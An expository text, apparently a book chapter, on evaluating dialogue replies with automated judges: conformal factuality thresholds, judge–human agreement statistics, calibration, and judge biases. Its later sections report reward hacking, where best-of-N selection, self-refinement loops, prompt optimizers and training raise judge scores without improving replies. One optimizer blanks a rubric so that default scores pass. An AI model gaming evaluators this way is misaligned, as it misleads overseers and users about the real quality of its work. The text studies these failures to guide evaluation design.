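1. Collect *n* replies, split them into claims and have people label each claim as true or false.
2. For each reply, record *r*, the highest score that the evaluator gave to a false claim. If the reply has no false claims, set *r* below every possible score.
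3. Sort the *n* values of *r* from lowest to highest.
4. Use the *k*th value as the threshold, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new reply, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

With 50 labelled replies and α = 0.2, *k* is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. The threshold is the 41st value, so at most nine of the labelled replies have a false claim that scores above it.

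The guarantee assumes that the new reply comes from the same source as the labelled ones, so that all *n* + 1 replies could equally well have arrived in any order. The new reply's *r* is then equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 values, so the probability that it is at or below the threshold is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. In that case, the method removes every false claim in the new reply, because each one scores at or below the threshold.

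The argument works for any evaluator, however poor, but a bad evaluator makes the method remove more true claims, and in the worst case nothing remains. The designer also can't set the error rate α below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of labelled replies. With 50 labelled replies, the lowest possible error rate is about 2%.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many contained it. Removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers with no false claims. On biographies, the share rose from less than a third to about 80%, with about half the claims removed. On questions that people had typed into Google, it rose from 78% to 93%, with about a quarter removed.

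Removing a false claim doesn't supply the correct one. If the method deletes "dogs stay free" from the hotel's reply, the guest still doesn't know about the charge for dogs. The $280 price left in the reply can also mislead the guest, because it covers only the room.

A designer can use the same argument to decide whether to send a whole draft or hand the conversation over. Suppose people label 99 drafts and find 20 bad ones. For a bad draft, *r* is its score, and for a good draft, *r* is below every possible score. With α = 0.05, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95. When the values of *r* are sorted from lowest to highest, the 79 good drafts come first, so the 95th value is the 16th-lowest score among the bad drafts. If the system sends only drafts that score above that value, it sends four of the 20 bad ones.

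The probability that a new draft is bad and the system sends it is then at most 5%. The error rate among the replies that users receive can be higher. If only half of all drafts pass, up to 10% of those could be bad.

The guarantee is also an average over all conversations and all possible sets of labelled examples. The system could therefore do very well on questions about breakfast and badly on questions about pets, and an unlucky set of labels can produce a threshold that falls short of the guarantee. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

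The guarantee also requires new conversations to resemble the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested thresholds set on claims from a different source and found that the guarantee didn't hold reliably. Some entailment-based evaluators did keep errors under control, but they lost many true claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to label claims and warns that systematic errors in those labels also weaken the guarantee.

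A threshold set using only labelled first drafts doesn't carry over to redrafts, because redrafts answer the harder questions and the generator has written them in response to the evaluator's feedback. The designer can instead set the feedback rule and the number of retries in advance, run the whole loop on a sample of conversations, and have people label the final drafts. A threshold based on these labels then determines which final drafts the system sends and which conversations it hands over. The designer needs new labels if the generator, the evaluator or what guests ask about changes.

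## How closely automated scores match human judgement

LLM judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least when the people are outside observers. People often disagree about whether a reply is helpful or natural, so this standard is lower than it sounds. Judges are also better at ranking whole systems than at scoring one conversation, but a revision loop depends on scores for single replies.

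### Measures of agreement

*Rank correlation* measures how closely an evaluator's ranking of replies matches people's ranking. The usual measure, Spearman's ρ, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. It ignores the level of the scores, so if people give three replies 3, 4 and 5 and the evaluator gives them 1, 2 and 3, ρ is 1 although no score matches. With a pass mark of 3, all three replies would pass on the human scores, but only one would pass on the evaluator's.

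*Raw agreement* is the share of replies on which the evaluator and a person give the same verdict, and it can be high by chance. If 95% of a hotel's replies are good and an evaluator flags 5% of them at random, it will agree with a perfect human checker 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, use the same arithmetic to show that 90% agreement can be worse than chance.

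Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with the formula that PARADISE applied to task success:

κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

The booking study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues gives a worked case. People and LLM judges read pairs of dialogues and chose the one that the user would find more satisfying, or called a tie. They agreed in 59.0% of ratings, with a κ of 0.337. Rearranging the formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

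chance = (observed − κ)/(1 − κ) = (0.590 − 0.337)/(1 − 0.337) = 0.38

The judges matched human verdicts about 59% of the time. Random verdicts with the same mix of choices would have matched about 38% of the time, so the judges achieved 21 of the 62 percentage points of improvement possible over chance.

Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

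Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. A weighted κ also gives partial credit when ratings are close. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement on alpha, but few studies of dialogue quality reach it.

### LLM-Augmenter's human raters

Microsoft's raters compared LLM-Augmenter with plain ChatGPT on 948 customer-service examples. They used a five-point scale, and Microsoft converted their answers to wins, ties and losses.

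| | ChatGPT | LLM-Augmenter | Agreement between raters (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response sounds more useful | 34.07 | 45.07 | 0.15 |
| Which speaker sounds more human | 30.92 | 35.22 | 0.07 |

If these figures are the percentages of comparisons each system won, about 21% of the usefulness comparisons and 34% of the humanness comparisons were ties.

Both differences were statistically significant, even though the raters barely agreed with each other. This can happen if each vote is mostly noise with a slight lean towards one system. 948 examples are enough to reveal the lean, but each vote is still weak evidence about any particular reply. An evaluator tested against these votes reply by reply would do poorly, however good it was. Higher agreement is possible, since the people who labelled replies for BEGIN reached about 0.7 on groundedness.

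Some of these figures may be wrong. Microsoft's text gives the gain in humanness as 12.9%, but the table implies 13.9% (35.22/30.92 = 1.139). Both usefulness figures also appear in another of Microsoft's tables as results for different quantities. For example, 34.07 is also the KF1 score without feedback. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### The 175 dialogue pairs

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues tested their satisfaction judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, on 175 pairs of simulated hotel and restaurant dialogues. Two paid annotators rated each pair on the same criteria as the judges, such as helpfulness, tone and clarity, and ignored whether the booking succeeded. The table averages the two judges' results.

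| | Judge and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% (κ 0.337) | 47.4% (κ 0.189) |
| Ratings without ties | 76.3% (κ 0.525) | 65.1% (κ 0.304) |
| Ratings without ties, where both judges agreed | 83.2% (κ 0.663) | |

Ties explain much of the disagreement in the top row. Annotators chose "about the same" in 22% of ratings, while Gemma 4 called a tie in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. A judge that never calls a tie can agree with at most 78% of these ratings. In a revision loop, such a judge will pick a winner between two equally good drafts, and the system may treat that choice as an improvement.

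The judges' lead over the annotators is easy to misread. When two annotators pick opposite sides, they score zero agreement with each other, but a judge that picks either side agrees with one of them. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular dialogue with probability *p*. Two annotators then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Setting this equal to 0.651, the annotators' agreement without ties, gives *p* ≈ 0.77. A judge that always picked the more popular dialogue would therefore agree with each annotator about 77% of the time, well above the 65.1% agreement between annotators. The real judges reached 76.3%, close to the best possible score under this simple model, which treats all pairs as equally hard.

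In seven or eight of the 175 pairs, a judge disagreed with a view that both annotators shared. That is under 5% of all pairs, but it may be nearly 10% of the 83 pairs on which the annotators agreed.

The study therefore supports using these judges to predict what a typical observer would prefer, but it doesn't show that they can predict what a particular guest needs. Most observers might prefer a warm reply with several suggestions, while a guest standing outside a full restaurant wants one address. No annotator was the user in the dialogue, and ordinary judges did poorly when Wang, Guo and colleagues tested them against users' own ratings.

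### A fair comparison with a person

Many studies report that an automated judge agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other, but these studies often compare the judge with the median human score and people with one another. The median is easier to match because it smooths out individual differences. If three people score a reply 2, 4 and 5, a judge that gives it 4 matches the median exactly, while no two of the people match each other.

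He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by holding out one human rater at a time and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others. They tested this on three existing collections of human ratings, covering summaries of computer code, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. In all three, the best automated judge from the original study performed worse overall than the held-out humans. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on this.

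A second distortion appears when researchers look only at items on which human raters disagree. Selecting these items guarantees low agreement among those raters, but the LLM judge's scores are not used in the selection. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging whether the content was adequate. He et al. then replaced the LLM judge with a person whose scores had not been used to select the items, and that person showed the same apparent advantage.

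Human raters can disagree on a large part of a dataset. Using a five-point scale, six people rated how well each of 400 descriptions captured a code change. They gave the same score to only 8.5% of the descriptions, and their scores differed by at least two points on nearly half.

In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue systems, Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five experts on 89.3% of the items, while the experts agreed with one another on 77% to 88%. Matching a majority is easier than matching an individual, so these figures don't show that the model judges better than an expert.

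In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, agreement (κ) was 0.63 between the judge and people and 0.56 between people. But the annotators could read the judge's written evidence, which may have swayed them towards its verdicts. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) reports 0.68 for its best judges and 0.65 between people, but it used only 37 conversations, so the 0.03 gap is not evidence that the judges are better.

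### Ranking systems and scoring replies

A judge can rank systems well even if it is mediocre at scoring single conversations. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) tested coding assistants that had to talk to a simulated user to find out what the user wanted. They combined four language models with three agent designs, and people rated 30 dialogues from each of the 12 combinations on a three-point scale. An LLM judge, Gemma 4, rated the same qualities.

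| Quality | Weighted κ on dialogues | Pairs of systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.70 | 100% of 42 |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 84.3% of 51 |

Coherence here means that the assistant's messages follow logically and lead towards solving the task. The judge agreed only moderately with people about coherence, but it put 43 of the 51 pairs of systems in the right order.

Averaging explains most of the difference. If a judge's random error on one dialogue has a standard deviation of σ, the error in its average over *n* dialogues has a standard deviation of

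σ/√*n*

Averaging scores over 30 dialogues reduces the random error to less than a fifth of what it is for one dialogue. A revision loop can't use this averaging because it decides on one reply at a time. If it compares a draft with a redraft, both scores contain random error, so the error in their difference is about 1.4 times the error in a single score.

The ranking test was also fairly easy, because King and Flanigan counted only those of the 66 pairs of systems (from twelve systems) whose human ratings differed significantly. A redraft is often only slightly better than the draft it replaces, so a redrafting loop involves many of the close comparisons they excluded.

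For a utility function, then, the κ of 0.51 matters more than the 84.3%. Even that κ comes from whole dialogues, where the judge could see how each conversation turned out. *Unjamming Deferrals* found the same gap on single replies, where GPT-5.4 matched people's average groundedness score but often not their individual scores.

Averaging scores over many dialogues reduces only random errors. A judge that consistently overrates long replies will still rank a long-winded system too high.

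### Which qualities judges score well

Comparisons are safest within a study, because studies use different people, scales and measures. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents that use software tools in multi-turn conversations. *ATOD* (2026) tests task-oriented systems that pursue several goals and sometimes make unprompted suggestions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of model behaviour, such as how guarded or deferential a model is. In each study, some qualities were much easier for the automated judge to assess than others.

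| Study | Scored better | Scored worse |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the task succeeded (κ 0.68) | Five aspects of dialogue quality (weighted κ 0.53) |
| *ATOD* | Whether a suggestion was grounded (95.3% raw agreement) | Whether a suggestion was beneficial (81.6%) |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* | Guardedness (correlation 0.60) | Deference (0.14) |
| King and Flanigan | Naturalness (weighted κ 0.70) | Coherence (weighted κ 0.51) |

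Automated scores match human judgement best when the conversation contains the information needed to score the reply. An automated judge can check whether a suggested restaurant appeared in the search results, but whether the suggestion helped depends on what the user wanted, which the conversation may not show. The agreement figures from *ATOD* come from an audit by one author and aren't corrected for chance, so the difference between them is more informative than their absolute values.

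Automated scores match human judgement better when a vague quality is broken into specific questions. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, people and LLM judges graded replies against written rubrics. Agreement (κ) ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 across six judges. A hotel would probably get more reliable scores by asking whether the reply gives the total price than by asking whether it is helpful. However, the score then covers only what the rubric mentions.

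Good scores for conversational quality don't show that the system completed the task. *ToolTurns* ranked models by rubric scores and by completed dialogues, and found a correlation of only 0.23 between the two rankings.

LLM judges match human judgement much more closely than word overlap with a reference answer does. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) had two people and two language models rate replies in casual conversations.

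| Ratings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two people | 0.44 |
| A person and a language model | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| A person and F1 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| A person and BLEU | 0.02 to 0.15 |

The test used only 20 dialogues, and one of the two raters was an author, so the exact values are unreliable. KF1 might track groundedness better than the F1 used here, because it measures overlap with the evidence rather than with a human reply.

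### Judges that disagree with themselves

An LLM usually picks each word partly at random, so an LLM judge can score the same reply differently on a second run. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts. The tasks included deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source and choosing the better of two conversations.

| Judge | Agreement with itself on summaries (α) | Agreement with itself on conversations (α) |
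|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. In a revision loop, a borderline reply might pass or fail depending on the run.

A designer can turn off a judge's randomness, but this only hides its inconsistency. With randomness off, the judges' balanced accuracy on summaries was slightly lower than the average of their single runs with it on. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, a small gain for three times as many calls, although the calls can run at the same time.

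Switching to a different judge can change more verdicts than rerunning the same one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same judge agreed 86% of the time, while verdicts from different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A business that replaces its judge with a newer model may therefore find that replies that used to pass now fail, even though the generator hasn't changed.

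Trivial edits to the prompt also shift scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges on the same items after adding typing errors or line breaks to the prompt, or replacing a few words with synonyms. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the quality of each item from the effect of the prompt. They then estimated *marginal reliability*, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty, and treated 0.7 as acceptable.

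On a set of knowledge-based conversations, yes-or-no scores had a reliability of only 0.34 to 0.53 for understandability and 0.70 to 0.73 for groundedness, which here means only that the reply used a given fact. For qualities such as naturalness and coherence, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability to at least 0.90, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

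More detailed instructions made most judges less sensitive to small edits. For GPT-4o's naturalness scores, sensitivity fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.47. The same prompt can have opposite effects on different judges, so a designer has to test the prompt and judge together.

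A good judge must be consistent, but consistency alone is little evidence that its scores are right. A judge that gives every reply 4 out of 5 is perfectly consistent, but its scores don't distinguish good replies from bad ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of repeated scores separately from their match with human ratings.

### Participants' own reports

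Automated satisfaction scores are better checked against reports from the people in the conversation than against observers' ratings. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which evaluates AI interviewers, used experts to check its automated judge on matters such as leading questions, but compared the judge's scores for comfort and overall experience with what participants reported.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) used participants' reports on a larger scale, from 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who talked for at least 25 minutes and then completed a survey. The researchers combined the survey answers into a success score from 0 to 1 and asked four small or medium-sized open-weight models to predict it.

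The judge with the best correlation, 0.32, distinguished the most successful conversations from the least successful 93.6% of the time, but always choosing the longer conversation was right 83.2% of the time. On more typical pairs, no judge reached 70% accuracy, and choosing the longer conversation was right 61.3% of the time. The result on typical pairs is more relevant to a revision loop, because a draft and its redraft are usually closer in quality than the best and worst conversations in a large collection.

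Showing a judge both conversations at once didn't reliably help. Two of the models chose the conversation shown first about 90% of the time. A system that asks a judge to compare two drafts should run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order.

### Calibrating a judge

Some LLM judges give higher scores than others. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues used two to rate, from 1 to 5, how well an assistant had adapted to the user. The unadapted assistant averaged 1.38 with Gemma 4 and 3.06 with GPT-5-mini, so a pass mark of 3 would be much stricter with Gemma 4. The two judges still ranked personality traits similarly by how much they benefited from adaptation, with rank correlations of about 0.9.

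*Calibration* uses a set of human ratings to convert a judge's scores to a human scale. Züfle and colleagues recommend running each new judge on the same 32 conversations, called anchors. If the people's scores on the anchors have mean μₕ and standard deviation σₕ, and the judge's scores have mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, a judge's score *c* becomes

*t*(*c*) = μₕ + (σₕ/σⱼ)(*c* − μⱼ)

The human scores on the anchors average 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge averages 6 out of 10 on the anchors with a standard deviation of 1.5, its score of 7.5 is one standard deviation above its average and becomes 0.785 + 0.094 = 0.879.

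This conversion never changes the order of the replies. In a loop with one judge, it has the same effect as choosing a different pass mark, so it can't correct a judge that scores the wrong reply higher.

Züfle and colleagues collected 200 phone calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent, and had listeners compare the calls. Calibration cut the average distance between the automated judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. But the best judge picked the agent that had done the task better in only 64.7% of pairs, about the same as always picking the shorter call (65.0%). Individual listeners agreed with the others 84.2% of the time. Larger judges may do better, but these judges' scores were still mostly unhelpful for identifying the better agent, even after calibration made them comparable.

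The method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* can also change the order. It assumes that people respond to a hidden quality *Z*ₕ and that the judge's own hidden score is

*Z*ⱼ = β*Z*ₕ + γ*X*

where *X* is a feature such as the length of the reply and γ is its extra influence on the judge. After estimating β and γ from human ratings, the method removes that influence:

*Z*ₕ = (*Z*ⱼ − γ*X*)/β

It then converts *Z*ₕ into a probability for each possible human rating. With few labels, a designer can leave out *X* and correct only the scale. In tests with 20 to 320 human labels, this simpler version predicted human ratings more accurately than the raw scores did, on average over six judges.

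With the features included, the method also shows where judges and people differ. All six judges gave longer replies lower scores than people did, contrary to the common finding that LLM judges favour longer replies. In one of the two datasets, creativity influenced people's scores more than the judges' scores, while bold text had more influence on the judges' scores. The differences were not significant on technical questions, although that sample was smaller.

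The correction treats human ratings as the standard, so it also carries over any biases the raters have. If raters prefer long replies because they look thorough, the corrected judge will score those replies higher too. A hotel should therefore calibrate its satisfaction score to guests' ratings, but check the prices and policies in replies against its records.

Researchers also need to test the judge on conversations they did not use to choose or calibrate it. *DialFork* (2026), which studies agents that skip or invent steps in a procedure, compared 13 judges with people on three tasks, including hotel booking, and then tested the best judge on flight booking and party planning. The sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for agreement between annotators on one question ran from 0.28 to 0.86. The paper therefore concluded only that the judge was within the range of human agreement.

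The test set for a revision loop should consist of single replies, including many near the pass mark, where scoring errors change what the user receives. It should also include redrafts, because agreement measured on first drafts may not hold once the system revises replies to raise their scores.

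## How scores rise without better replies

A draft can score higher because it is better or because the evaluator overrates it more. A system that keeps the highest-scoring draft selects for both. Repeated revision and training can make this worse by steering the generator toward whatever the evaluator overrates. The most effective remedies use information from outside the evaluator, such as a database record, a human label or a known correct answer.

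### Why the top score overstates quality

Suppose a system writes 16 drafts of a reply and sends the one with the highest score. Each draft's score is

*S* = *Q* + *E*

where *Q* is the draft's true quality and *E* is the evaluator's error. Let *Q* and *E* be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.

The highest of 16 independent normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft has an average score of

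1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5

*Q* and *E* have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.25, and its score overstates that quality by about 1.25. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a general formula. Let *V* be the variance of the error, λ the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and *m* the expected maximum of *N* standard normal variables. The winner's score overstates its quality by

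√(*V*(1 − λ)) × *m*

In the example, *V* = 1 and λ = ½, which gives 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25. Because *m* grows with *N*, the overstatement grows with the number of drafts.

Selection still helps in this example. The average quality is 0 for a random draft, 1.25 for the winner, and 1.77 for the draft a perfect evaluator would pick. But a developer who judged the benefit by the winner's score would think it was twice as large as it is.

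A loop that keeps a redraft only if it scores higher has the same problem. Its log would list every accepted redraft as an improvement, including any that were worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change that always lowers quality by an amount *e*, measured with a random error whose standard deviation is also *e*. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53*e* on average, so a loss of *e* looks like a gain of about 0.5*e*.

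Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These loops revised instructions rather than single replies, but a developer does much the same when tuning a chatbot's prompt on a handful of test conversations.

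### When more drafts make the reply worse

When errors are independent, extra drafts always raise quality, though slowly. Real evaluators can also make rare, large errors. Suppose 1% of drafts contain something that leads the evaluator to give them the top score, though their true quality is −3. The other drafts behave as before.

| Drafts | Winner's quality, independent errors only | Chance that at least one draft has the overrated feature | Winner's quality with the rare error |
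|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 3.9% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 7.7% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 14.9% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63.4% | −1.25 |

As the number of drafts grows, the winning draft's score keeps rising, but its quality peaks at around nine drafts and then falls. This is reward hacking without training, since the generator does not change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about selection and notes that some scoring errors do no harm, such as adding the same amount to every score.

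*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes how to estimate where quality turns down. Let *u* be a draft's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let *g*(*u*) be the average true quality of drafts at that rank. The average quality of the best of *N* drafts is

∫₀¹ *g*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

As *N* grows, the factor *N* *u*^(*N*−1) puts nearly all the weight on the top ranks, so the result depends on whether the highest-scoring drafts are good. Once people have rated one pool of drafts, a designer can use the formula to estimate quality for any number of drafts up to the size of the pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks for the number of drafts at which true quality peaks. It tests this on summaries, using a scorer that the researchers deliberately made misleading at its highest scores.

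### What LLM judges overrate

KF1 overrates copied text, which is easy to predict from its formula. The biases of LLM judges are harder to predict, and some have changed as models have improved.

Length is the best-known example. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer reply no more often than the annotators did when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 percentage points more often when it was at least twice as long as the other.

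Newer judges can be biased against longer replies instead. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges released in 2026, and all five tended to reject the better of two answers when it contained padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the judges preferred longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Designers therefore need to test the judge they use, for example with padded and unpadded versions of the same reply.

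Tone also affects scores. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident answers, even wrong ones, among the known biases of LLM judges, but does not quantify it. Lukassen and colleagues measured the effect of emotional tone, using answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges had this bias too. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

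The same study found that LLM judges' bias toward an answer's position has almost disappeared. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from the 2026 judges beyond the changes expected by chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

A generator can also raise its score by copying the judge's wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that checked documents for compliance problems and explained its findings. An automatic optimizer rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying problems.

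Feedback text can also let a dialogue system raise its score without improving its reply. If the feedback asks the hotel's assistant to "clearly state all applicable charges", the redraft may open with "Here are all applicable charges" and still omit the $15 charge for the dog.

Many judges also favor replies from their own model or a related one. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with a related generator and found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of them. GPT-4o-mini favored its own replies by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B was slightly biased against its own. The preference was stronger for naturalness and overall quality than for safety. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a review, so the exact figures may partly reflect individual tastes.

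If one generator writes all the drafts, this bias may raise their scores about equally and have little effect on which draft scores highest. It can still push more bad drafts above a fixed threshold.

People can also try to fool an evaluator, so a business whose evaluator reads text from outsiders has to plan for attacks as well as errors.

### Five rounds of essay revision

Revision can inflate scores even if nobody trains the generator. Pan, He and colleagues gave an early demonstration with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and wrote feedback. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. This cycle ran for five rounds.

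The researchers let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model. They recruited 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators scored each essay, and no annotator saw two essays from the same series. A second copy of the judge also scored each essay, without seeing the history or influencing the revisions.

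With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's overall scores then rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other qualities, the annotators saw no improvement after the first round or thought the later versions were worse.

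The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but each combination had only 23 essays, so there may still have been a gap. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high in the middle rounds, but the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising by the end.

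Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the second copy of the judge was also the same model, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones. The shared record of drafts and feedback seems to matter too.

### From essays to dialogue

Many dialogue systems could have this problem, because it is convenient to use one model to draft and criticise replies and to keep the whole exchange in its prompt. An easy remedy is to score each redraft in a new prompt that leaves out the earlier drafts, scores and feedback. The prompt should still include the conversation with the customer, since PolicyGuard's verifier couldn't recognise a permitted change without it. The system can use a separate prompt to check whether the redraft corrects a particular fault.

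The evidence for this remedy comes from essays and two old models. Pan and colleagues did not test short replies, replies based on evidence, or different models as author and judge. A dialogue loop usually stops after one or two rounds, so its scores have less time to drift. Scores for facts such as prices may drift less than scores for style, because the system can check facts against a record. Friendliness and helpfulness are about as subjective as the qualities the GPT-3.5 judge scored wrongly, so their scores probably need the closest monitoring.

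### Adding judges

Another obvious remedy is to use several judges and hope that their errors cancel out. This works only for errors the judges don't share. If ρ is the correlation between their biases, Arbuzov calculates that averaging *k* judges reduces bias as much as averaging

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges are worth 1.1.

LLM judges share many errors. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' test agreed more with each other (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote of the five had an average F1 of 48.9%, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4%.

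Training can make shared errors more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without access to the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to make the answers it had accepted more likely. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other judges also became more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

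| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model that wrote the answers | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Judges from all three families must accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted, so the pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model reasoned normally and got about 84% right, the pass rate exceeded the true accuracy by only 8.6 points after training. Similarly, if 80% of a hotel's drafts are good, its evaluator can overstate that share by at most 20 points.

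### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better than adding judges. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only instructed to work out the problem and compare. A judge that has already written its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it independently makes the same mistake.

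In the hotel example, the judge could calculate the price of the stay from the records, write down $310, and compare it with the draft's $280. This method suits prices, dates and other facts with one right answer. It is less useful for tone, because a reply can be friendly in many ways.

In Wahi's production report, one part of the system used a judge to score software quality from 1 to 5. Four attempts to improve the judge's rubric produced no gain in exact agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The original rubric had reached 46.3%, so the gain over it was smaller, at three of the 54 software directories.

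### A blank rubric and other production failures

Wahi's report also shows how an optimizer can exploit the software around a judge. A program repeatedly rewrote the software judge's instructions and kept the version whose scores were closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned ordinary prose instead of scores, and the system silently recorded a 3 for everything because it couldn't find any scores to read. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the placeholder.

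A constant score can have a lower average error than a real judge if the judge is too generous. Suppose experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average absolute error is 1.33, but giving every program a 3 reduces it to 0.67.

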